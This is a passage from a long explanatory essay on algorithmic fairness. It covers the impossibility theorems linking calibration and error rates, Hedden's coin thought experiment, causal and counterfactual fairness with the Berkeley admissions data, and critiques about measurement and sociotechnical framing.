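The identity explains much of what ProPublica found about COMPAS. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. Part of the difference in false positive rates arose because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were rearrested and only 52% of the White ones. Different cut-offs could have changed those percentages. Chouldechova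 tried cut-offs that made the scores wrong equally often about both races. Precision stayed at 59% for White defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so predictive parity no longer held.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem about scores. The first of its three conditions is calibration within each group. The other two extend equalized odds from decisions to scores by requiring that the average score be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

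The proof turns on the total score in each group. Under calibration, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let v be the average score of people who would repay and u that of people who would default, with both the same in every group. Then (1 − p)u + pv = p, which rearranges to

u = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)

In the loan example, u must equal 1.5 × (1 − v) for group A and about 0.43 × (1 − v) for group B. Both equations hold only if v = 1 and u = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations become one, which has many solutions, including the useless one of giving everybody the same score. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores arise, so it also applies to a judge's private estimates.

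Weakening calibration doesn't necessarily remove the conflict. Some philosophers prefer a milder condition called base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) showed in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that this condition also conflicts with equalized odds outside trivial cases. With u and v as before, the average scores differ by (v − u) times the difference in base rates, so v − u must be 1, which again means perfect prediction.

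### How far a tolerance helps

The theorems concern exact equality, but few regulators would object to false positive rates of 20% for one group and 21% for another. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) therefore examines how often the criteria can hold approximately. The researchers used a computer to search a grid of possible base rates, precisions and error rates, and counted the combinations in which precision, false positive rates and false negative rates all matched between groups within a tolerance. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations worked as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points. Approximate equality was easier to achieve when base rates were near 50%.

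In the loan example, the groups' base rates differ by 30 points, but their true positive rates, false positive rates and precisions can still all match within a five-point tolerance. Suppose the bank approves 240 creditworthy people and 20 who would default in group A, and 126 creditworthy people and 18 who would default in group B. The true positive rates are 80% and 84%, the false positive rates 10% and 5.1%, and the precisions 92.3% and 87.5%. This requires a much better model than the one with equalized odds, which approved 40 people in group A and 70 in group B who would default. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, either the base rates must approach equality or the predictions must approach perfection.

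Bell and colleagues also tested real data on school exams, loans, diabetes and the American population. For each dataset, they checked whether all three gaps could be kept small by some selection in which 30% of the people selected were wrongly chosen. In Taiwanese loan data, where 21% of women and 24% of men had the outcome, selections of every size worked. In Bangladeshi diabetes data, with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, only selections of 5% to 10% of the patients worked. No selection worked for a Ukrainian language exam with base rates of 4% and 11%, so a small difference in base rates does not guarantee that a suitable selection exists.

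These experiments show that suitable selections exist, but not that a bank could find them. The optimiser used the true outcomes to pick people, whereas a model has to pick them from inputs alone. A tolerance in percentage points is also loose when rates are low. False positive rates of 1% and 5% differ by only four points, yet the error affects innocent people in one group five times as often as in the other. Still, developers should calculate whether a given set of tolerances is attainable before giving up on any criterion. This is possible because base rates are known before training, as far as the labels can be trusted.

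### People and coins

Hedden responds to the theorems differently, suggesting that if the criteria cannot all hold, most of them may never have been requirements of fairness. A single perfectly fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require it.

In a thought experiment, 40 people each receive a random weighted coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and are then randomly assigned to two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on the label as each person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm doesn't use the room assignments.

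In Room 1, twelve people hold coins labelled 0.75 and eight hold coins labelled 0.125. In Room 2, ten hold coins labelled 0.6 and ten hold coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, ten people in each room get heads.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
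| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. It satisfies only one of Hedden's eleven criteria, calibration. The violations occur because Room 1 contains clear cases and Room 2 contains borderline ones, which produce more errors under any rule.

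Predictions about coins harm nobody, but Hedden argues that even if prizes and penalties were attached to them, the algorithm would still not treat anyone worse because of their room. He agrees that rooms are unlike races, which have a history of oppression and affect people's circumstances, but a counterexample need not be realistic to refute a claim that a criterion is always necessary. His argument is compatible with unfairness elsewhere, such as in the way courts use a score, and with treating a violated criterion as evidence that something is wrong with the algorithm.

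A more damaging reply is that a coin's label is a fact about that coin, whereas a machine learning model predicts one person's behaviour from data about other people. A summary of this reply for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system, but argues that they remain relevant and may be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. In the loan example, if the bank holds detailed records on group A and thin ones on group B, creditworthy people in B will look like borderline cases because of what the bank failed to collect. The bank could have prevented their higher error rate, whereas the errors in Room 2 were not preventable.

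In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that predictive parity bears on what a decision-maker should believe, while error rates bear on how people are treated. She pays particular attention to the ratio of false positives to false negatives. COMPAS made false positives 1.6 times as often as false negatives for Black defendants and about half as often for White defendants, so its errors tended to overstate the risk of Black defendants and understate that of White defendants. Hellman treats such an imbalance as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof. That caution is justified, because the ratio is 3 in Room 1 and 1 in Room 2 even though the algorithm applied the same cut-off to everybody.

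### Is calibration enough?

A model can easily satisfy calibration, the criterion that survives Hedden's test, and still make bad decisions. The model trained only on the group column scores every member of A at 0.6 and every member of B at 0.3. These scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet the model refuses all 150 creditworthy people in B. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. In a talk abstract posted under the title *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the researcher Sharad Goel likewise calls calibration generally desirable but "little guarantee that decisions are equitable". He also criticises equalising error rates, which can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

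In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) disputes the usual reason for valuing calibration, which is that a calibrated score means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. COMPAS scores, for example, were roughly calibrated by race, but in ProPublica's data 61.2% of the men rated high risk reoffended, compared with 47.5% of the women. Calibration by race therefore gives a judge little information about what a Black woman's score means.

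Requiring calibration in every group would not solve this, because only a perfect predictor can achieve it. For any other model, one could define a group of exactly the people it gets wrong. Some training methods aim for calibration across a large collection of overlapping groups, but someone still has to choose the collection. Miscalibration by race can still be harmful under Hu's argument, but the reason for checking race in particular, such as the history of discrimination, has to come from outside the formula.

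Calibration can also conflict with hiding the protected attribute from the model. The bank that knew only postcodes gave everyone in the north of the city a score of 57%, but members of A living there repaid 60% of the time and members of B only 30%. Without other information, the bank could correct those scores only by looking at each applicant's group. Hedden discusses a similar case and leans towards keeping calibration and letting the model use the protected attribute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the opposite of American lenders.

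## Can causal models tell fair differences from unfair ones?

The group criteria use only each person's group, outcome, and score or decision. They don't account for how a difference between groups arose, although that often determines whether people consider it fair. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the paper that proposed equalized odds, describes this limitation and gives two scenarios that no such criterion can distinguish.

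In the first world, a lender gets the most accurate score by combining an applicant's group with their financial record. In the second, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, because people with the same wealth are equally likely to repay, though one group is richer. The first score looks like profiling, and the second much less so. Yet the paper gives formulas under which group, repayment and score are distributed identically in the two worlds. In both, 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay, and a score of 0.5 means a 73% chance of repayment for everyone. Any criterion calculated from only those three variables therefore gives the same result for both lenders. Telling the lenders apart requires knowing what went into each score and which variables caused which.

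### The Berkeley admissions

In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Comparing men and women who applied to the same department makes the gap look less like discrimination. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives figures for the six largest departments.

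| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments. Their overall rate was lower because just over half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 7% of the women did. If each department had received equal numbers of men and women, and its admission rates had stayed the same, the six departments together would have admitted 39% of the men and 43% of the women.

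The arithmetic shows that the gap came mainly from where people applied. To decide whether the university was fair, someone still has to judge whether it should be held responsible for that.

### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph records assumptions about what affects what. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means the first may directly affect the second. The Berkeley graph has arrows from gender to department, from department to admission, and from gender to admission. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out a direct effect.

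Equations can then describe how each variable depends on the ones pointing to it. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a simplified version of Berkeley with only two departments, arts and sciences. X is 1 for men and 0 for women, and S is 1 for people who apply to the sciences and 0 for people who apply to the arts.

- chance of applying to the sciences = 0.5 + λX
- chance of admission = 0.1 + αX + βS

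The gap between men's and women's admission rates is α + λβ. If λ = 0.2, α = 0 and β = 0.7, the gap is 14 percentage points and comes entirely from the choice of department. If α = 0.14 and β = 0, the gap is again 14 points but comes entirely from the university favouring men. We can't tell these cases apart from the gap alone, but we can from admission rates by department, because the sciences admit applicants at a far higher rate than the arts in the first case and at no higher rate in the second.

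An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Changing "female" to "male" on every woman's form, without changing her department, would have no effect in the first story but raise women's admission rate by 14 points in the second.

A counterfactual asks what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose that income in thousands of dollars is 30 + U for members of group B and 40 + U for members of group A, where U stands for everything else about the person. An applicant from B earns 35. Answering the question "What would she earn if she belonged to A?" takes three steps:

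1. Infer her hidden factor from the facts, which gives U = 5.
2. Change her group to A in the equations.
3. Recalculate her income with the same U, which gives 45.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. For a member of group B with other recorded inputs x, the condition on the bank's decision D is

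P(D would be 1 if G were A | G = B, inputs x) = P(D = 1 | G = B, inputs x)

A bank that requires an income of at least 40 violates this condition, because it refuses the applicant who earns 35 but would have approved her if she had been a member of A. A bank that decides on U alone satisfies it.

Their training algorithm works as follows:

1. Someone supplies a causal graph with equations, including hidden factors that the protected attribute does not affect.
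2. For each person in the training data, the computer infers the hidden factors from the recorded inputs and the protected attribute. If several values are plausible, it draws a sample of them.
3. The computer trains a model in the ordinary way, using only the hidden factors and any inputs that the protected attribute does not affect.

For a new applicant, the computer infers the hidden factors again and averages the model's predictions over the plausible values.

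The second step uses the protected attribute, so this method is the opposite of fairness through unawareness. Kusner and colleagues show why the attribute is useful with an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. If the relationships are linear, adding race to the model removes the problem, because the model can subtract the part of the preference for red that is unrelated to aggression.

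The team also predicted first-year grades for 21,790 American law students from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores, race and sex. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.873 for a model with all the inputs and 0.894 for a model without race and sex. One counterfactually fair model assumed that race and sex shift each score by a fixed amount, subtracted those shifts and used only the remainder. Its error was 0.918. A second fair model inferred a hidden "knowledge" variable and had an error of 0.929. The fair models' errors were therefore 5% to 6% larger than the error with all the inputs. To check the two ordinary models, the researchers simulated the same students with a different race or sex. Predictions changed with race but hardly with sex. The simulation used the team's own causal graph, so it cannot test whether that graph is right.

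If the hidden factors have the same distribution in every group, as the law school models assume, predictions based only on those factors also satisfy demographic parity. One paper was titled "Counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity", a claim that *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes. But predictions can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. The bank that approves 300 creditworthy members of A and 300 randomly chosen members of B satisfies demographic parity, but it refuses some creditworthy people in B whom it would have approved had they belonged to A.

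Kusner and colleagues also argue that the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity doesn't matter when group membership affects the outcome. Both criteria measure predictions against the full outcome, and they think a fair model should predict only the part that group membership does not cause. But a bank that followed this advice would knowingly predict repayment less accurately.

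### Splitting a gap into paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of the protected attribute on the decision. Berkeley's admissions would be unfair under this definition even if no department ever looked at an applicant's gender, because gender affected which department people applied to. Path-specific fairness lets people decide which paths through the causal graph are unfair, and forbids only the effects along those paths.

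Suppose that race affects a student's educational opportunities, and that better opportunities add 60 points to an admission test score through real preparation and 40 points through coaching in test technique. A college might consider the effect of preparation fair and the effect of coaching unfair. To apply path-specific fairness, it calculates what each student would have scored if they had kept their own preparation but received the other group's coaching. It then corrects only for the 40 points from coaching, whereas counterfactual fairness would require correcting for all 100.

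Plečko and Bareinboim use the same idea to measure where a gap comes from. They sort the variables into the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators that the attribute affects, and confounders that are associated with the attribute but not caused by it. They then split the gap into a direct part, an indirect part that runs through the mediators, and a "spurious" part that comes from the confounders.

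The bank's original model approved 60% of group A and 25% of group B. Group A also happens to be older, which gives its members longer credit histories. Suppose each applicant's chance of approval starts at 1% and rises as follows:

| Reason for approval | Added chance | Share of A | Share of B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belonging to group A (direct) | 5 points | 100% | 0% | 5 points |
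| Steady job, which group affects (indirect) | 50 points | 80% | 40% | 20 points |
| Long credit history, due to age (spurious) | 20 points | 70% | 20% | 10 points |

The contributions add up to the full gap of 35 points. In American and European law, the direct part corresponds roughly to disparate treatment, which means using the protected attribute in the decision. The other parts fall under disparate impact, where a neutral rule hurts one group, and a lender may defend such a rule as necessary to its business. A court can use the split to see how much of the gap depends on that defence. The split also reveals effects that cancel out. For example, a model can satisfy demographic parity because a direct effect of 20 points against group B offsets an indirect effect of 20 points in group B's favour. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a model to close the total gap almost never guarantees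 that the separate effects disappear.

In Adult, a standard income dataset, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) attributes about 16 points of a 19-point gap between men and women to a direct effect of gender. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same three-way split to language models.

A gap can sometimes be divided into these parts in more than one way. In the six Berkeley departments, applying the men's admission rates to the women would have left the women's overall rate at 30%. The direct effect is then zero, and the choice of department explains the whole 14-point gap. But applying the women's rates to the men would have raised the men's overall rate from 44.5% to 51.5%. The direct effect is then 7 points in favour of women, and the choice of department explains 21 points. The results differ because women's largest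 advantage was in department A, where few women applied. Anyone who reports such a split has to state which group was the baseline.

### Nobody can fully check the graph

Kusner and colleagues concede that data cannot confirm the equations behind a counterfactual, even if researchers could experiment on every variable. If half of group A and half of group B repay their loans, group membership may make no difference to anyone, or half the population may repay only as members of A and the other half only as members of B. Randomly assigning people to groups at birth would not distinguish these cases, because both would produce 50% repayment in each group and each person can be observed in only one group.

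Defenders reply that every judgement about fairness depends on beliefs about causes, and that drawing a graph at least makes those beliefs explicit. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) makes this argument and warns that ideas of fairness that conflict with the real causes can mislead. Developers who cannot agree on a graph can require a model to be approximately fair under several graphs at once.

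This is a good reason to draw the graph, but it doesn't make the resulting numbers reliable. Any route missing from the graph counts as a direct effect. If Berkeley had not recorded departments, the entire gap would have looked like direct discrimination, and the 16 points in the income data may include the effects of unrecorded routes too. Omissions can also hide discrimination. If the few women who applied to department A were exceptionally strong candidates, the department could have discriminated against them and still admitted 82%.

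Causal models are hard even to start building for photographs, because the inputs are pixels and nobody has a graph of how a person's group affects them. NH-Fair, a benchmark of fairness methods for images, leaves out causal methods for lack of such graphs.

### Is sex a cause?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the graphs themselves. Causal models assume modularity, which means that one can change a single arrow without changing the rest of the system. The Berkeley graph therefore treats sex as a trait that would stay the same if it no longer affected which subjects people chose. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that such patterns are part of what sex means in society. Similarly, they argue, belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass are part of what makes Catholicism what it is, rather than effects of being Catholic, so it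 makes little sense to ask for the effect of Catholicism with all of these held fixed.

In their second example, an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes. This is irrational and perhaps cruel, but it lacks the particular wrong of sex discrimination because attached earlobes have no social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be discrimination in the full sense. The "indirect effects" therefore make the direct effect wrong, and a method that removes them also removes the reason for concern. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would still use diagrams, but to show which social practices make up a category.

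Kusner and colleagues had defended treating race and sex as causes. In their view, an intervention on race is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. Researchers can, for example, randomise the names on job applications and so change the race that an employer perceives. This works well for measuring the direct effect on a decision, since the employer does see one name or the other, although Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most readings of such experiments make the same mistake about race. It works much less well for counterfactual fairness, which requires knowing what a person's education and income would have been after a whole life in another group. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, call that idea "difficult, and perhaps impossible, to make precise".

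### When fair policies are worse for everyone

Causal fairness can have bad results even when the graph is correct. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) studies a college that can admit only a limited share of its applicants. It considers path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness as a special case, and causal versions of equalized odds. One of these versions requires equal admission rates across groups among people who would graduate if admitted, and also among people who would not.

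Their main theorem has these conditions:

- The people whose preferences count agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and they rank applicants within each group in the same order. They may disagree about how much diversity matters.
- Every group can contain applicants worth admitting.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies smoothly, so that no large set of applicants is tied. For path-specific fairness, this must hold jointly for applicants' values in their actual group and in the counterfactual one.
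- Path-specific fairness compares applicants within a finite number of categories, at least two of which can contain members of every group. (One version of equalized odds needs a similar condition.)

Under these conditions, for almost every possible population, whenever a policy satisfies one of the definitions, the college has the resources to adopt another policy that all these people would prefer. "Almost every" is meant in the technical sense that the exceptions together have zero size, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has zero area.

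The proof for equalized odds starts from the fact that an efficient policy has a cut-off for each group. If admission rates must be equal among future graduates, one group's cut-off determines the others, and the limit on places then fixes them all. This leaves only one candidate policy, which would also have to equalise admission rates among people who would not graduate. It does so only by coincidence, and a slight change in the population would make those rates unequal. The argument doesn't depend on causality, and the paper extends it to ordinary equalized odds.

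In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, every causal definition tested led to fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could have achieved. Counterfactual and path-specific fairness did worst, because they forced the college to admit people by lottery. Both definitions require an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of all the people that applicant might have been in the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, this is possible only if everyone in that average has the same high chance, so everybody must have the same chance.

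This second result requires that race can affect every other input and that any test score could turn into any other if the applicant's race changed. It does not hold if race shifts all scores by the same amount. In the example with 40 points of coaching, the college could set one group's cut-off 40 points lower. The main theorem doesn't cover a fixed shift either, because an applicant's actual value then determines the counterfactual one exactly. Neither result applies to the law school model that subtracted fixed shifts, but Nilforoshan and colleagues consider the assumption of a fixed shift unrealistic for test scores.

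The theorem's "everyone" includes only people who judge a policy by whom it admits, such as officials who want graduates and diversity. It excludes an applicant who would lose her place under the better policy and anyone who values equal treatment for its own sake. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the loss, which could be small.

Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints and choose whichever policy has the best expected results, counting diversity as one of them. This still takes causal reasoning, but about the effects of admitting someone, which are easier to study than the effects of race. It also requires people to agree on how many fewer graduates they would accept for a more diverse class. The best policies generally use a different cut-off for each group, which American lenders could not legally do.

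## What has to be judged before any formula applies?

The statistical and causal definitions of fairness start from data, such as a bank's record of who repaid, so someone must first decide whether the data describe people accurately and whether removing a difference in the data would make the decisions just. Critics of formal fairness argue that no formula can make these judgements, while defenders reply that writing a rule down forces people to make them openly.

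### Do the records show people as they are?

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish three spaces. The "construct space" contains the qualities a decision-maker wants to know about, such as an applicant's ability to repay a loan. The "observed space" contains what the records show, such as past repayments. The "decision space" contains the possible results, such as approval and refusal. An algorithm only turns observations into decisions, so anyone who claims that it treats people according to their real qualities has to assume something about how the observations arose.

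The paper formalises two such assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", any two people differ about as much in the records as they do in reality. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualities, so a large gap between them in the records must be a distortion.

Each assumption supports a different kind of algorithm. If, for example, the records misstate the distance between two people by at most 0.05 and the algorithm adds at most another 0.05, the decisions about them can differ by at most 0.1 more than the people do. An algorithm that treats similar records similarly therefore also treats similar people similarly. If the groups are really equal, an algorithm that gives them equal results keeps them equal, however distorted the records are.

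So far, we have assumed that 30% of group B in the loan example would repay. Suppose the bank instead inferred that figure from old loans, and consider two explanations for it.

- Both groups borrowed on the same terms, and the 30% is a fact about the applicants. Even a bank with perfect foresight would then make mistakes if it had to approve both groups at the same rate. To make 450 loans, it would approve 225 people from each group, refusing 75 people in A who would repay and lending to 75 in B who would default.
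- Members of B paid much higher interest, and on A's terms 60% of them would have repaid too. A bank that trusts its records will then approve only the 150 people in B who would repay even at the higher rate. It will refuse another 150 who would have repaid on A's terms.

If the bank kept no record of interest rates, its data look the same in both cases. It could find out which case holds by offering A's terms to a random sample of applicants from B. But Friedler and colleagues allow another reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but the bank should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as poor schools. The mathematics is the same, but this second reading is a moral position that no experiment could confirm.

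Reality may also lie between the two assumptions. If 45% of group B would repay on equal terms, a lender that trusts the records will overestimate the gap between the groups, and one that equalises approvals will ignore it. Friedler and colleagues show that both kinds of algorithm discriminate in this case. Their guarantee for equal groups also has the same weakness as demographic parity, because it does not restrict who gets the loans within each group.

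*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that arrest records pose the same problem. True reoffending is usually impossible to measure, so a court has to make an assumption about whether it differs between groups.

### What does the label measure?

Social scientists have long studied how to measure things they cannot observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply these methods to algorithms. They call an unobservable quality such as risk, merit or a teacher's effectiveness a "construct". To measure a construct, someone has to choose observable facts to stand in for it and assume how those facts relate to it. COMPAS, for example, treats reoffending as a new arrest within two years. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who uses past salary to measure the quality of employees,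 which builds existing pay gaps between men and women into the measure.

A bad measurement can do harm without any prejudice or machine learning. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid within a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

Jacobs and Wallach ask first whether a measurement is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by their students' test scores. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Jacobs and Wallach then ask whether the measurement is valid, and they divide this into seven questions.

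| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's score jumps from 6 to 96 |
| Content | Does the measure cover the construct and nothing else? | Arrest records omit many crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other trusted measures? | A teacher with excellent reviews gets a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | The cost of care reflects access to care as well as illness |
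| Predictive | Does it predict related facts not used to build it? | Height should help predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers know about the construct? | Low social status should go with worse health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers "teach to the test" |

Validity is a matter of degree, so these questions can expose a bad label but cannot certify a perfect one.

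Fairness is itself a construct, and people disagree about what it means. Jacobs and Wallach argue that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about values rather than about how to measure fairness, and that the mathematics made this harder for defendants and the public to see. A formula can also fail to match the idea behind it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) observes that liberal philosophers such as Robert Nozick want people to be treated equally whatever the outcome, but that researchers have often translated "equal treatment" into demographic parity, which requires equal outcomes.

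### What an abstract model leaves out

Computer scientists routinely describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this habit misleads people who work on fairness, because fairness is a property of a whole institution, such as a court, and not of the software inside it. They describe five "traps".

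The framing trap is leaving out the people who act on a model's output. Suppose a risk model recommends releasing 70% of defendants in each of two groups. If a judge follows the recommendations for one group but detains a fifth of the people the model recommends releasing in the other, the release rates are 70% and 56%. The court's decisions then violate demographic parity even though the model's recommendations satisfy it.

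The portability trap is reusing a tool where its assumptions fail. French engineers designed lighting equipment that failed in West Africa because they had not considered how villages would share generators or pay for electricity. Similarly, code labeled "fair" for hiring may rest on assumptions that are wrong for bail, and the assumptions behind bail code may hold in one court district but not in the next.

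The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Whether a decision is legal often depends on the reason for it as well as the result. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for a lawful reason is not, although the outcome is the same. American regulators have an "80% rule", which compares the rates at which an employer selects different groups. Researchers have turned this rule into a definition of bias, but in law it is only the first step in an inquiry. The employer can show that its test was related to the job, and the person complaining can then show that a less discriminatory test would have worked equally well.

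The ripple effect trap is the mistake of ignoring how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. Judges pass sentences for several reasons, including rehabilitation and deterrence. A dangerousness score may lead them to give more weight to keeping people locked up, simply because that purpose has a number attached.

The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be technical. A jurisdiction that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release everyone charged with a non-violent crime instead of building a fairer risk score.

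The paper supports these warnings with examples but doesn't measure how often each mistake occurs. It also doesn't reject formal methods altogether. For instance, it recommends that designers include judges' reactions in their models, which could avoid some of the framing trap. It is harder to see how code could accommodate a concept of fairness that voters and courts keep revising.

### Closing a gap in an unjust world

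Even with accurate records and a good label, making groups equal may be the wrong aim. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, compare fairness metrics to "ideal theory" in political philosophy, in which philosophers describe a perfectly just world and judge the real one by how far it is from that ideal. But moving closer to the ideal in one respect can make things worse. A perfectly just society might have no policies that take race into account, but abolishing such policies today would not necessarily bring that society closer.

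Their main example comes from real data on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. Some training methods require equal admission rates for men and women without giving the model applicants' gender. The model therefore relied on proxies, such as chosen subfield. It favoured applicants in subfields with many women, such as human-computer interaction, and penalised those in subfields with few, such as machine learning. The overall gap in admission rates closed, but women in the subfields with the fewest women were worse off.

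Because the group criteria ignore how a gap arose, they also treat different cases alike. Black and Asian students are both represented in American higher education at different rates from White students, and both differences violate demographic parity. But discrimination helps explain the low number of Black students, whereas Asian students are well represented despite discrimination. Some injustices involve no gap. A judge who refuses parole to everyone satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds but wrongs every prisoner who deserved release.

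Fazelpour and Lipton argue that the impossibility theorems do not mean fairness is impossible. A bank controls its own predictions but not the society that produced its applicants' base rates, so it cannot remove every disparity by itself. Someone still has to decide which disparities matter and what the bank owes the people affected. If high interest caused group B's defaults, the best remedy may be a cheaper loan. No constraint on approval rates would lead to one, because the model can only approve or refuse.

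Fazelpour and Lipton's alternative is to start from a specific injustice, find out what causes it and who is responsible, and study what a proposed remedy would do over time. This would be hard for a bank to do, and it involves the same uncertainty about causes as drawing a causal graph. They accept that metrics are useful for spotting problems, but object when companies treat them as proof of fairness. The hiring company Pymetrics, for example, used demographic parity alone to claim that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias".

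### The case for explicit rules

People make biased decisions too, and their bias is often hard to prove. A manager may lie about why he rejected an applicant, or may not know. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. Jon Kleinberg and his co-author Sendhil Mullainathan had earlier helped prove one of the impossibility theorems.

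Their argument separates the "trainer", the procedure that builds a model from past data, from the "screener", the finished model that scores applicants. People choose which outcome the trainer predicts, which inputs it may use and how it is trained, including on which past cases. Any gap in the screener's results must come from these choices or from differences between the groups that arose elsewhere. An investigator can examine each possibility:

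- The chosen outcome is on record. If a police force trains a model to find recruits who will make many arrests, people can ask why it didn't choose officers who build good relations with residents.
- The investigator can change one fact about an applicant, run the screener again and see whether the decision changes. A human manager cannot reliably answer that question.
- The investigator can train a new model on the same data. If it predicts much better than the employer's, the employer may have built a poor model carelessly or on purpose.

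Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that better predictions can help disadvantaged groups directly. They cite an estimate that an algorithm could allow New York to jail 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who make up nine in ten jail inmates, would benefit most. These gains are possible in principle, but the actual benefit would depend on how judges used the scores.

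All this requires companies to store their training data and records and let investigators examine them. Without rules requiring this, the authors warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Some systems, such as online advertising, retrain so often that no complete snapshot may exist. The Obermeyer team's study of the health model supports both the argument and the need for access, since it depended on records that outsiders rarely get.

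Formal rules can also expose disagreements. Fazelpour and Danks point out that people with different values can often support the same policy, but they almost always need different objectives for a model. Two bank managers might both want to lend "prudently". If one thinks a default is as bad as losing a good customer, and the other thinks it is twice as bad, the first will approve applicants with at least a 50% chance of repaying and the second will require 67%. They have to agree on a threshold before the bank can use the model. Jacobs and Wallach's worry still applies, because applicants who cannot read the objective will not know that anyone made a choice.

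Jared Sylvester and Edward Raff offer a more practical defence in the *Bulletin of the Technical Committee on Data Engineering* (2020). They argue that developers should make good-faith attempts at fairness before philosophers settle their debates, because the present situation is probably unfair already. This is a good reply to anyone who would wait for a perfect definition, but it is weaker against the admissions example, where the attempt itself harmed some of the women it was supposed to help.

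### What would count as evidence?

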